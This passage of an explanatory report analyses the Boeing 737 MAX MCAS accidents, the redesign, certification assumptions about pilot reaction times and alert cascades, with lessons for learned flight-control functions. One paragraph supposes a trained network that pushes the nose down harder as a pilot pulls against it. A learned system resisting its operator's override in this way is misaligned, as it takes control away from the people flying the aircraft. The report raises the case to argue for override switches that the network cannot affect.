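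Over the next five minutes MCAS acted 21 times, and the captain trimmed back each time. By KNKT's timings, MCAS moved the stabilizer for about 95 seconds in total. At 0.27 degrees a second, that is about 26 degrees of nose-down movement, one and a half times the stabilizer's entire range. With the flaps up, the captain's switches moved the stabilizer more slowly, at about 0.2 units a second judging from the recorded positions, so he had to trim for roughly four seconds to undo three seconds of MCAS.

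The first officer had spent much of this time looking for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain then asked him to fly. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds, then confirmed that he had control. When MCAS next acted, the stabilizer was at 5.4 units.

| Seconds after he took control | MCAS move | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer after the MCAS move | His pull on the column |
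|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not given |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |
| 59 | until the recording ends | none | | |

After taking control, he responded to every MCAS move, but he trimmed for only 10 seconds in total against 23 seconds of MCAS, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. In the formula, his p was smaller than d, so four rounds brought the stabilizer almost to its stop.

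After MCAS had moved the trim twice, the crew of Ethiopian 302 identified the trim system as the problem and used the cutout switches. But they had not fully corrected the first move, so the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, leaving only the hand wheel, which is harder to turn at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches, so someone had probably turned the power back on, perhaps to get the electric trim back. That also restored power to MCAS, which moved the nose down for the last time five seconds later.

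The captain of Lion Air 610 overrode MCAS 21 times, so Barkett and colleagues oversimplify when they write that the pilots of both flights "were unable to override the system". The pilots had several ways to stop MCAS, and each had a serious drawback. The thumb switches stopped it for only five seconds. The cutout switches stopped it for good but also disabled the electric trim that the crew needed to reverse its stabilizer movements. On older 737s, pulling back on the column stops any nose-down stabilizer movement. MCAS has to move the stabilizer while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing had disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

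### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The table lists the main changes in the FAA's review and the faults they remove.

| Original fault | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | The computers compare both sensors, and a lasting difference of more than 5.5° switches off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight | The differences on all three flights would have switched it off |
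| The pilot's trim switch reset MCAS, which acted again after five seconds | MCAS acts once per high-angle event and resets only when the measured angle falls well below the threshold | A sensor that stays high cannot cause repeated moves |
| Each move started from wherever the last had left the stabilizer | MCAS and speed trim switch off if the stabilizer gets too far from its position at the first activation | The pilots can always hold level flight with the column alone |
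| A fault inside one flight control computer could drive the stabilizer | Each computer checks the other's trim commands and shuts them off after one second of disagreement | The crew does not have to react quickly |
| Manuals and training left MCAS out | Boeing revised or added eight procedures, and the FAA required MCAS training | Crews know that the function exists |

When the two sensors agree to within 5.5°, the software applies a second filter, which takes the median of the left reading, the right reading and the filter's previous result. The result can rise only if both readings are higher than the previous result, and it then equals the lower reading. A sensor that reads 5° too high therefore cannot switch MCAS on early.

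The changes overlap. MCAS now acts only if the measured angle of attack rises through the threshold after the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. On both accident flights, the left reading was already far too high when the flaps came up, so this condition would probably have prevented even the first MCAS movement without comparing the sensors. The FAA does not expect MCAS to ever reach its new position limit.

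The limit is still worth having because two sensors can be wrong together, as on XL Airways 888T, and if both read high by a similar amount they will pass the check. If the computers detect a fault in one sensor, MCAS goes on working with the other alone, and the FAA relies on a second independent failure in the same flight being extremely improbable. In either case MCAS could still make a single false move of up to 2.5 degrees, but the pilots could hold the nose up against it. Boeing's claim that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again" is well founded for a single bad sensor.

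Switching MCAS off makes the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow, and this lasts for the rest of the flight. The FAA sensibly accepted this because airliners rarely get near a stall, and MCAS can do much more harm when it activates when it shouldn't than when it is unavailable.

### A checklist for learned functions

Engineers had written every rule in MCAS, and Boeing could have described all of them to pilots. A learned function may hide its authority even from its manufacturer. The faults in MCAS lay mostly in what its output could do, though, and an output can be limited in the same way whether a written rule or a network produces it. That makes this one of the safer analogies between the accidents and learned automation. Four requirements follow for any learned function that can move a control:

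1. The manual states which control it can move, under what conditions, how far and how often, and how to stop it.
2. A limit applies to the total movement since the pilots last accepted the control's position, as well as to each command.
3. When the pilots override the function, it stays off until they switch it on again, and they keep every control they need to undo what it did.
4. Any change that widens the conditions in which it acts, or lets it move a control farther, reopens the hazard assessment.

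A few lines in the manual would have met the disclosure requirement for MCAS. Telling pilots that it works only with the flaps up could have saved Lion Air 610. Nobody can read such conditions from a neural network's weights, but the manufacturer can enforce them with a few lines of conventional code that set the network's output to zero unless the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The manual can then state these conditions accurately, whatever the network has learned.

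The limit on total movement matters even more for a network, which may issue many tiny commands. At 20 commands a second, a network that moves the stabilizer at the same rate as MCAS changes it by only 0.0135 degrees each time. Every command would pass a check on its size, yet in one minute they could add up to 16 degrees. The limit has to be on position:

|θ − θ_ref| ≤ A

Here θ is the stabilizer's position, θ_ref is the position the pilots last accepted, and A is the largest difference they can overcome with the column alone. Engineers can calculate A from the aircraft's aerodynamics without knowing anything about the network. Choosing when to update θ_ref is harder. It has to change during a flight because the aircraft needs different trim as its speed and weight change. But if it updated every time a pilot released the trim switch, the system would repeat the original MCAS's fault, treating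 a brief touch of the switch as a sign that the pilot had accepted a badly placed stabilizer. The redesigned MCAS updates its reference only after a minute on autopilot, or five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold.

A network can also counteract a pilot's override in a way that MCAS could not. For example, if a network is trained to hold the nose steady in gusts, a pilot raising the nose produces measurements much like those from a gust, so the network pushes the nose back down. If the pilot pulls harder, the network pushes harder. To prevent this, the off switch should act on conventional code between the network and the control, so that the network cannot affect whether it is connected.

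Reassessment is the hardest of the four to apply to a learned function, because the function's scope can grow unintentionally. Suppose a trim-assist network, trained on flights between Mach 0.6 and 0.8, never commands more than half a degree and does almost nothing at other speeds. Pilots report that the column feels too light in slow turns, so the engineers add recordings of slow flight and retrain the network. The new version handles the turns well and has a lower average error, but it also trims the nose down by up to two degrees in slow, straight climbs. Its inputs, outputs and requirements have not changed. A reviewer could find a changed Mach condition in one line of conventional code, but the only visible change in the network is to a few million weights, and the function still has its old hazard rating.

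Engineers can look for such growth by running both versions on the same flight conditions and listing every case in which the new one commands more movement. A computer can quickly run the 40,000 cases produced by combining 20 speeds, 20 angles of attack, 10 weights and 10 centre-of-gravity positions. The method becomes impractical with many more inputs, because a network with 20 inputs, each tested at 10 values, would need 10²⁰ cases. The conventional code around the network gives better protection. If that code blocks all commands below Mach 0.6, the retrained network can do nothing there until an engineer edits the limit, a visible change that can trigger a new assessment. The network could still change unnoticed inside the permitted range, so engineers still need to compare the versions there.

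Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers in general gather fresh safety evidence for each new generation of a system, independent of how well earlier versions performed. They base this on three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in failure. The history of MCAS also suggests that fresh evidence is not enough alone. Boeing did evaluate the larger MCAS in a simulator in 2016, but the pilots experienced the stabilizer movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. If Boeing had fed a false angle of attack to the real function and let the simulator run, the second nose-down movement would have come within about half a minute, once a pilot had trimmed and let go of the switch.

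## Seconds to respond: what certification assumed about pilots

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major" partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and stop it within seconds. This expectation affected the design because a failure's rating in the functional hazard assessment determines how rare the failure has to be and how much redundancy the system needs.

### How pilots change a failure's rating

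The table gives the four classes and the limits that regulators usually apply to airliners.

| Class | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control capability, less redundancy or a higher workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A workload so heavy that nobody can count on the crew to work accurately, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
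| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and never from a single failure |

Engineers rate the result of a failure after the pilots have responded to it, and this can lower the rating by more than one class. Suppose that a failure occurs λ times per flight hour, and that crews mishandle a fraction q of these events and lose the aircraft. The rate of losses is then

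λ × q

and it has to stay below one in a billion. If engineers rate the failure "major", λ can be as high as one in 100,000, so crews may mishandle at most one event in 10,000. A "hazardous" rating leaves room for one in 100. Manufacturers do not normally make this calculation. They assume that the crew responds correctly, which amounts to setting q at zero.

The rating also affects how many sensors a system needs. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) repeats the agency's long-standing view that a single failure cannot count as extremely improbable. A function whose failure is catastrophic therefore cannot depend on one sensor. Boeing gave MCAS a lower rating, which did not require a second sensor.

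### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

Boeing told the NTSB that its hazard assessments for flight controls rested on assumptions that included these four:

1. Pilots readily recognise a control movement they did not command, and can counter it with the normal controls and no special procedure.
2. Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
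4. Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA's flight test guide even stated that, because pilots act at once, heavy short-term forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". Near the end of Lion Air flight 610, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force.

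The third assumption fits MCAS especially badly. The captain of Lion Air 610 retrimmed 21 times, as Boeing expected, and the failure continued.

In the simulator test behind the rating, the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and see the nose going down. Boeing explained that it wanted to study how pilots responded to a false activation, whatever its cause. The simulator tests therefore measured how pilots react to a stabilizer problem on its own. But on the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before the first accident, the false angle of attack also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several alerts at once. It left judgment of the accident pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

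Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the four-second response time was one reason for the "major" rating, and that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments after enlarging MCAS. The NTSB, however, describes a simulator re-evaluation in 2016. The two accounts may concern different documents, but under either one, no pilot had faced the whole failure.

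### The pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had early evidence that some pilots would be slow to respond. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an email that a Boeing engineer sent colleagues in November 2012 about simulator sessions with two company pilots. Both pilots had faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and found the failure "catastrophic". According to later Boeing documents, the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover.

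The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots respond quickly enough for a "hazardous" rating, or whether Boeing should assume that some would be too slow and choose "catastrophic". Boeing chose "hazardous" for this manoeuvre, which lies outside normal flying and so was rated separately from the "major" case. It later left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so airline pilots never got the knowledge the engineer had in mind.

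Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic. The committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had not known about this finding when he approved MCAS.

If only one pilot in 100 were that slow, a test of two pilots would include a slow one about 2% of the time. The result is hard to reconcile even with the one-in-100 allowance of a "hazardous" rating, although two pilots are a tiny sample and a wind-up turn is harder than a normal climb. Airline pilots are unlikely to be faster than Boeing's own.

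The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, not Boeing. The guidance assumes that pilots will recognise a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure within that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several aviation authorities, found no studies to support the FAA's recognition and reaction times, and noted that pilots may take significantly longer in accidents.

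### Four seconds, ten seconds and repeated moves

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who used the cutout switches after four seconds would have stopped it after about 1.1 degrees. If the pilot took ten seconds, MCAS would already have completed its full 2.5-degree move, about 1.4 degrees more.

A pilot who uses the thumb switches and leaves the power on gets a different result. Suppose the pilot reacts to every move after four seconds, trims nose-up for two seconds and lets go. At 0.2 degrees a second, the approximate rate on Lion Air 610, this restores 0.4 degrees. MCAS starts again five seconds later. Each round lasts 11 seconds and leaves the stabilizer 0.68 degrees further nose-down.

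| Pilot's response | Time elapsed | Stabilizer out of position by |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout switches after 4 seconds | 4 s | 1.1° |
| Cutout switches after 10 seconds | 10 s | 2.5° |
| Thumb switch after 4 seconds, held for 2, three rounds | 33 s | 2.0° |
| Thumb switch after 4 seconds, held for 2, six rounds | 66 s | 4.1° |
| Thumb switch after 10 seconds, held for 2, three rounds | 51 s | 6.3° |

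Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two full MCAS moves without any correction, a total of 5 degrees, the column became "too heavy" to move. The pilot who always reacts in four seconds would pass that point about 70 seconds after the first move began, so a pilot can meet the four-second assumption every time and still lose control.

Boeing employees came close to this conclusion before certification. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed MCAS countering his trim inputs during a slow manoeuvre. An engineer raised this, and a colleague replied that it was not a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting that month also considered a false angle of attack, but decided against a redesign because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would react to the failure too. On the accident flights,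 those reactions added to the crews' difficulty.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activation. They judged it "no worse than" a single activation, according to a presentation Boeing gave the FAA after the Lion Air crash.

### Why certification gives pilots any credit

Manufacturers could hardly certify an airliner without counting on its pilots. When one of two engines fails just after take-off, the thrust of the other swings the nose to one side, and many types can roll and crash unless the pilot corrects with rudder. Jet engines fail far more often than once in a billion hours, but regulators accept the risk because pilots regularly practise this failure in simulators and it looks much the same each time.

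An automatic function that replaces the pilot's response needs its own sensors and authority over the controls, and it can fail too. A fixed response time has the practical advantage that every manufacturer has to meet the same test.

The NTSB notes that FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume pilots will respond correctly partly because manufacturers must show that their controls and warnings minimise crew errors. Boeing assumed a correct response without examining the warnings that a false angle of attack reading would set off. According to a 2002 joint FAA and industry study, no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a given design. The NTSB thought better methods had probably become available since then, but certification did not require them.

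The need for some credit is therefore a good reason not to set q at one, but it doesn't justify setting q at zero or choosing four seconds without evidence.

### What regulators have changed since

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX wherever the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account every alert that a failure could produce (A-19-10). It asked for the same reassessment of all other US-certified airliners (A-19-11) and for the FAA to notify foreign regulators (A-19-12). It also called for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots (A-19-13) and for rules and guidance that would make manufacturers use them (A-19-14). A-19-15 and A-19-16 concern alert design, which the next section covers.

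The NTSB (2019) asked for a reply to its seven recommendations within 90 days. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told the Senate a month later that the assessment process behind MCAS was still in use for current and future designs (Sumwalt, 2019, in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*). Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 repeated all seven recommendations.

Congress took up the same problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which calls for safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times. The MCAS redesign achieved much of what A-19-10 was meant to achieve, because a single faulty sensor no longer causes repeated stabilizer movements that the crew must stop.

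Progress on the general rules is harder to find. The FAA rule of 2024 deals mainly with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. It added definitions of major, hazardous and catastrophic failures to the airliner standards (Part 25). Canada's regulator had proposed adding how hard the pilot has to work to keep control to these definitions, so that a failure requiring "considerable" compensation would be major and one requiring "intense" compensation would be hazardous. The FAA declined, saying the definitions already covered crew workload and matched EASA's. It also moved the phrase about exceptional piloting skill or strength from the flight control rule to its guidance, so the second of Boeing's four assumptions remains in place.

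The FAA names four NTSB recommendations that the 2024 rule addresses, and none of them dates from 2019. The most similar of the four, from 2014, calls for the FAA to train its certification engineers to check that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when they assess new technology. An engineer with that training could ask a manufacturer how it arrived at its four-second assumption, but would still lack the tested methods that A-19-13 called for.

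The FAA proposed further changes to Part 25 in June 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, lists changes to cabin layouts, emergency exit lighting, lavatory fire protection and oxygen outlets, but none to response times. One proposed change addresses pilot error by requiring propeller aircraft to have a device that keeps the crew from moving a power lever below flight idle in the air, unless the aircraft is certified for it. The device would physically block the error, so the safety assessment would not need to assume that pilots avoid it.

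### The navigation fault of October 2026

The FAA relied on pilots again in October 2026, when it reviewed a software fault in some 737 MAX flight computers. During certain procedures after a missed approach, the fault can make VNAV, the automated function that manages the aircraft's vertical path, unavailable, which adds to the pilots' work at a critical time. The FAA delayed certification of the 737 MAX 10 over the fault, but a week later it decided that the fault was not a safety concern because the pilots keep full control and the indications to them are "clear and unambiguous" (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). Boeing is developing a permanent fix and has given operators procedures to use until then.

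Counting on pilots to respond is much more reasonable when VNAV stops working than it was for MCAS. The failure does not push a control against the pilots, and the aircraft does not drift further out of trim while they work out what has happened.

Whether the indications are clear enough still depends on what crews notice. The crew of Asiana 214 missed a mode label that was in plain view. A missed approach also begins close to the ground, while the crew is changing thrust, flaps and landing gear. The FAA or Boeing could test the claim by giving airline crews the fault without warning in a simulator and counting how many miss an altitude or a turn.

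### Counting on pilots to rescue a learned function

Developers of learned functions have a stronger reason to count on pilots than Boeing had, because they cannot show that a network alone is safe enough. For the camera network in the first section, testing could show only that the rate of large errors was below about 3 in 10,000. If every large error destroyed the aircraft unless the crew stepped in, and each flight hour included one approach, crews would have to catch all but about one in 300,000 large errors to keep losses below one per billion flight hours.

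If N crews face an unannounced failure in a simulator and all of them recover, the trial shows only that the true proportion of crews that would not recover is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

| Claim: fewer crews fail than | Crews needed if none fails | Crews needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 300,000 | about 900,000 | about 1.4 million |

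Each crew can take part only once, as in the mode-display trial described earlier. A trial with 300 crews is feasible if several airlines add it to the simulator training that their pilots already do. It could justify lowering a failure's classification from "catastrophic" to "hazardous". Lowering it to "major", as Boeing did with MCAS, would take 30,000 crews. Pilots can therefore contribute a factor of about 100 to the safety case of a learned function, and the rest has to come from limits and monitors written in conventional code.

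The trial should measure whether the aircraft gets back within its limits in time, counting from when the network first goes wrong. Measuring pilots' reaction time to an obvious jolt would be misleading. If the camera network's error grows by half a metre a second, the aircraft may be only two metres off the centreline after four seconds, a deviation most pilots would ignore.

Choosing which failures to simulate is harder for a neural network than for a stabilizer motor, which can run away in only two directions. Engineers would have to search for inputs that mislead the actual network, then feed them to it in the simulator so that all the resulting alerts appear too. They should pick the errors that are hardest to notice and those that leave the least time to respond.

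The crews should be ordinary airline pilots from several companies, including some who are new to the aircraft type, and their training on the function should match what airlines will provide. Test pilots would make the results look too good. The Boeing pilot who responded quickly in 2012 had help from a colleague, so in some runs the second pilot should be busy with the radio or a checklist. Some failures should come after an uneventful hour or two. Even then, the results would be somewhat optimistic, as in any simulator study.

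Measuring should continue after the function enters service. The Lion Air crew of 28 October 2018 landed safely, but their slow response already contradicted Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure at once. A safety case that relies on pilots' responses should state in advance which events will require a review, and airlines should report those events even when the flight lands safely.

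## Warnings that arrive together: alert design from Air France 447 to the 737 MAX 10

On the accident flights, one false sensor reading set off all the alerts that Boeing had left out of its simulator test of MCAS. Several alerts from one underlying fault are called a warning cascade. Cascades are common on airliners because each system monitors its own inputs and reports its own loss of function. A bad sensor that feeds five systems can produce five messages, none of them about the sensor.

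### Ranking alerts and holding them back

Certification rules sort alerts by how quickly the crew must act. A red warning requires immediate action. An amber caution requires immediate attention and action soon after, and an advisory may require no action. Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The US rule, which the NTSB quotes, also requires that crews be able to understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided".

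Aircraft differ in how they connect an alert to a checklist. On the A330, a central screen called ECAM lists faults in order of priority and shows the actions for most of them. The 737 has no such screen. Its lights and short messages appear in different parts of the cockpit, and the pilots look up the matching checklist themselves.

Computers also suppress some alerts. They hold back minor ones during the fast part of the take-off run, when a distraction could lead a pilot to abandon a take-off that was safer to continue. They block others when the data behind them look invalid. Suppression prevents many false alarms, but the crew cannot tell whether an alert is silent because all is well or because a computer has suppressed it.

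### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped when the pilot pulled up

The A330's stall warning consists of a voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a red Master Warning light. It comes on when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which falls as the Mach number rises. The warning depends on airspeed in two ways, and both silenced it on Air France 447.

In the first seconds, the iced probes made the Mach number look far too low, so the stall-warning threshold jumped to about 10°, well above the true angle of attack. The crew heard the warning for a second or two. According to the BEA, it should have continued until about 10 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and then sounded again for two more seconds.

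The second failure came after the probes had cleared. The aircraft was falling with its nose up, at an angle of attack of about 40°, which at times caused the measured speeds to drop below 60 knots. When all three measured speeds are that low, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch off the stall warning, because the vanes that measure the angle need enough airflow to line up with it. Lowering the nose could therefore make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while pulling up could stop it. The warning restarted ten times during the last 163 seconds, and on at least two of those occasions the pilot flying responded with a nose-up input that silenced it.

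The 60-knot rule checked inputs before using them, as an earlier section recommended. It silenced a true warning because the computers gave no warning both when the aircraft was not stalled and when they lacked valid data to determine whether it was. A safer rule would keep the warning on until valid data showed that the angle of attack had dropped below the threshold. It would need an exception on the ground, where the speed is normally below 60 knots, and a landing-gear switch can provide that. The BEA asked EASA to review how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

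The crew might have missed the stall warning even if it had sounded continuously. Another alert, a chord that signals a departure from the selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Pressing the Master Warning button would have cancelled the chord, but that button was not lit. One of the pilots pressed the Master Caution button beside it, which was lit in amber. This cleared the caution, but the chord continued.

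The ECAM display was little help either. It has room for seven lines, and a crew has to deal with the top messages and clear them to see any others. New messages of higher priority kept changing the list, and no message identified the blocked probes. Once the low-speed marker vanished from the speed scale, the stall warning had no visual symbol of its own, and the Master Warning also lights for many other emergencies.

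The BEA reviewed research on why people ignore alarms. People tend to disregard sounds that are harsh, rare and unreliable, and they usually trust sight over hearing when the two conflict. All of this applied to the stall warning. In alternate law at cruise altitude, moderate turbulence alone can briefly set it off, so a pilot who has heard it before may well have heard it when the aircraft wasn't stalling.

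### One false angle of attack on the 737 MAX

The MAX crews had the opposite problem, a false stall warning that did not stop. The table shows how one wrong reading from the left vane spread.

| What the crew met | How the false reading caused it | Matching procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker on the captain's side, from rotation | The reading was above the stall threshold | Stall recovery |
| IAS DISAGREE | Computers use angle of attack to correct the measured pressure, so the left speed read low | Airspeed Unreliable |
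| ALT DISAGREE | The same correction made the left altitude read low | ALT DISAGREE |
| Nose-down trim after flap retraction | MCAS acted on the reading | Runaway Stabilizer |

The last procedure was the urgent one, but it was the only one of the four without its own alert. The crew had to recognise the need for it from the trim wheel and the heavier column. The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft the night before the accident went through all three checklists in the table. Boeing had an alert called AOA DISAGREE, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which neither accident aircraft had.

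The NTSB compared these crews with the crew of Air France 447 and concluded that none of them had a tool to show which action came first. In September 2019 it asked the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better (A-19-15), and then to require such tools on airliners (A-19-16). An FAA team had described the problem in 1996, writing that the variety of secondary alerts on some aircraft made it hard to find the primary failure. The BEA had made a similar request to EASA after Air France 447, but EASA's response was rated only "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed by February 2019, a month before Ethiopian 302 crashed.

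The NTSB cites research finding that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources, narrow attention and delay the right response. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a related effect in radiologists. When they searched a chest scan for lung nodules, 83% did not report a matchbox-sized gorilla that researchers had pasted into the image, though many had looked straight at it. The figure does not transfer to a cockpit, because the radiologists were searching images and not listening to alarms, but it does show how much experts can miss when they focus on a specific task.

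### The alerting rule and the exemption for the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The aircraft certification act of December 2020 bars the FAA from certifying an airliner design unless its crew alerting system has certain functions. Boeing was still seeking approval for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, and the act's deadline threatened both. Congress waived the deadline for both in December 2022, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) says the alerting requirement now covers only applications submitted on or after 27 December 2020.

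In exchange, Congress required every MAX to be fitted with an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalent designs. The deadlines run from the certification of the MAX 10, and the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* tells operators that Boeing, as the type certificate holder, bears the cost.

| Date | Event |
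|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 7 |
| 20 October 2026 | FAA certifies the MAX 10 |
| October 2027 | New MAX aircraft need the additions to receive an airworthiness certificate |
| October 2029 | No MAX may operate in the United States without them |

The FAA (2026) announced the MAX 7 approval after almost a decade of review. It had required changes to the flight-control software, alerting system and engine anti-ice system. The FAA said these changes address the 2020 act and NTSB recommendations, but did not list the recommendations. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls the larger MAX 10 the first aircraft certified under the act's full requirements. These requirements cover safety assessments and human factors, but the alerting rule did not apply to the MAX 10 because of its application date.

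One argument for the exemption is that airlines will fly the MAX 10 alongside the MAX 8, often with the same pilots, and a very different alerting system in one of them could cause mistakes of its own. But the exemption also leaves the 737 with its scattered alerts. The additions deal with false angle of attack readings, which started the cascade that led to both accidents, but a blocked pitot probe on a MAX could still produce several messages that the crew would have to connect for themselves.

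### Stopping the cascade at the sensor

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the new system, in which five monitors check whether each vane's behavior is physically plausible. As the nose lifts at take-off, a vane should swing briefly to a high value. Once the aircraft has enough speed, the vane should read near zero. A vane that hits a bird may jump to a very high value and lose its heating current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the main displays show "AOA FAIL" and which side the faulty vane is on.

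Keeping a false value out of the speed, altitude and trim calculations is better than diagnosing a cascade after it has begun, because it leaves much less to diagnose. The Lion Air vane, which read about 20° too high throughout the flight, should fail the check after take-off. The Ethiopian vane jumped to 74.5° shortly after lift-off, much as Boeing describes for a bird strike. Vanes that freeze in cruise, as on XL Airways 888T, would pass both take-off checks. Boeing describes only three of the five monitors, so it is unclear whether another would catch frozen vanes.

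Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX and say that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of failures and the number of false alerts on flights with healthy vanes, and Boeing's account gives neither. If there were 30 failures and the monitors caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The evidence would also be weaker if the engineers had designed the monitors with those same failures in mind. The flight tests cannot establish the false alert rate. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 flights for the whole programme, which is far too few to measure a rare error.

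If the monitors miss a fault, the pilots can pull a switch that silences the stick shaker. Canada's regulator required a way to do this when the MAX returned to service in 2020, because the constant noise and vibration affected the pilots' ability to fly. Such a switch would have helped both MAX crews. On Air France 447, however, the warning was true, and a crew that doubted it might have silenced it. The switch is safe only if pilots have good evidence that the warning is false, so the checklist should have them use it after "AOA FAIL" or a comparison of the two vanes, not because the noise is hard to bear.

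### How many alarms would be false

Engineers cannot write physical checks like Boeing's for every fault, and a learned detector is an obvious way to fill the gap. It could be trained on recorded flights to recognise a failing sensor, pump or engine. Its problem is that the faults are rare. If a fault occurs on a fraction p of flights, and the detector catches a fraction s of the faults and gives a false alarm on a fraction f of healthy flights, then the share of its alarms that are false is

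f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + s·p]

Suppose the fault occurs once in 100,000 flights and the detector catches 99% of cases. These are illustrative figures.

| False-alarm rate per flight | False alarms in 100,000 flights | True alarms in 100,000 flights | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

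A detector that is right on 99.9% of healthy flights sounds excellent, but 99 of every 100 alarms it gives would be false.

If the similarity detector from the earlier section on false sensors were made less sensitive, so that it gave only one false alarm in 100,000, it would miss about 90% of unfamiliar inputs. Adding a second check based on different evidence works better. Suppose one check gives a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, another does so on one in 100, and the crew gets an alert only when both agree. The combined false alarm rate is then one in 100,000, provided the two checks err independently. They don't if the same ice or glare misleads both.

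A detector whose alarms are mostly false should not trigger a red warning, but it may still be useful for sending messages to maintenance engineers, since a false alarm then leads to an inspection on the ground. The Lion Air engineers never learned that the new vane was wrong, so even a detector with many false alarms could have helped them. For alerts in flight, a designer can work backwards from the table. If half the alarms are to be true, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than the rate of the fault itself. To show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 healthy flights without a false alarm. Boeing's several million records would be enough to do this for its monitors.

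### Naming the cause, and naming the wrong one

A learned system could also use the whole pattern of alerts to identify the underlying fault, as the NTSB asked. In a simplified aircraft, a blocked pitot probe disturbs only the speed reading, a blocked static port disturbs speed and altitude, and a false reading from an angle-of-attack vane disturbs both and sets off the stick shaker. All three alerts together therefore suggest a faulty vane, but a blocked static port on an aircraft about to stall produces the same three. This second case is so rare that a system trained on realistic frequencies would nearly always be right to blame the vane, but when it was wrong, it would tell the crew to ignore a real stall warning. Comparing the aircraft's two vanes would distinguish the cases, because both read high in a real stall.

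Whether a named cause helps depends on how crews do without it. Let c be the proportion of crews who mishandle the event with no diagnosis, a the proportion with a correct diagnosis and b the proportion with a wrong one. If the diagnosis is correct with probability q, naming it reduces mishandling when

q > (b − c) / (b − a)

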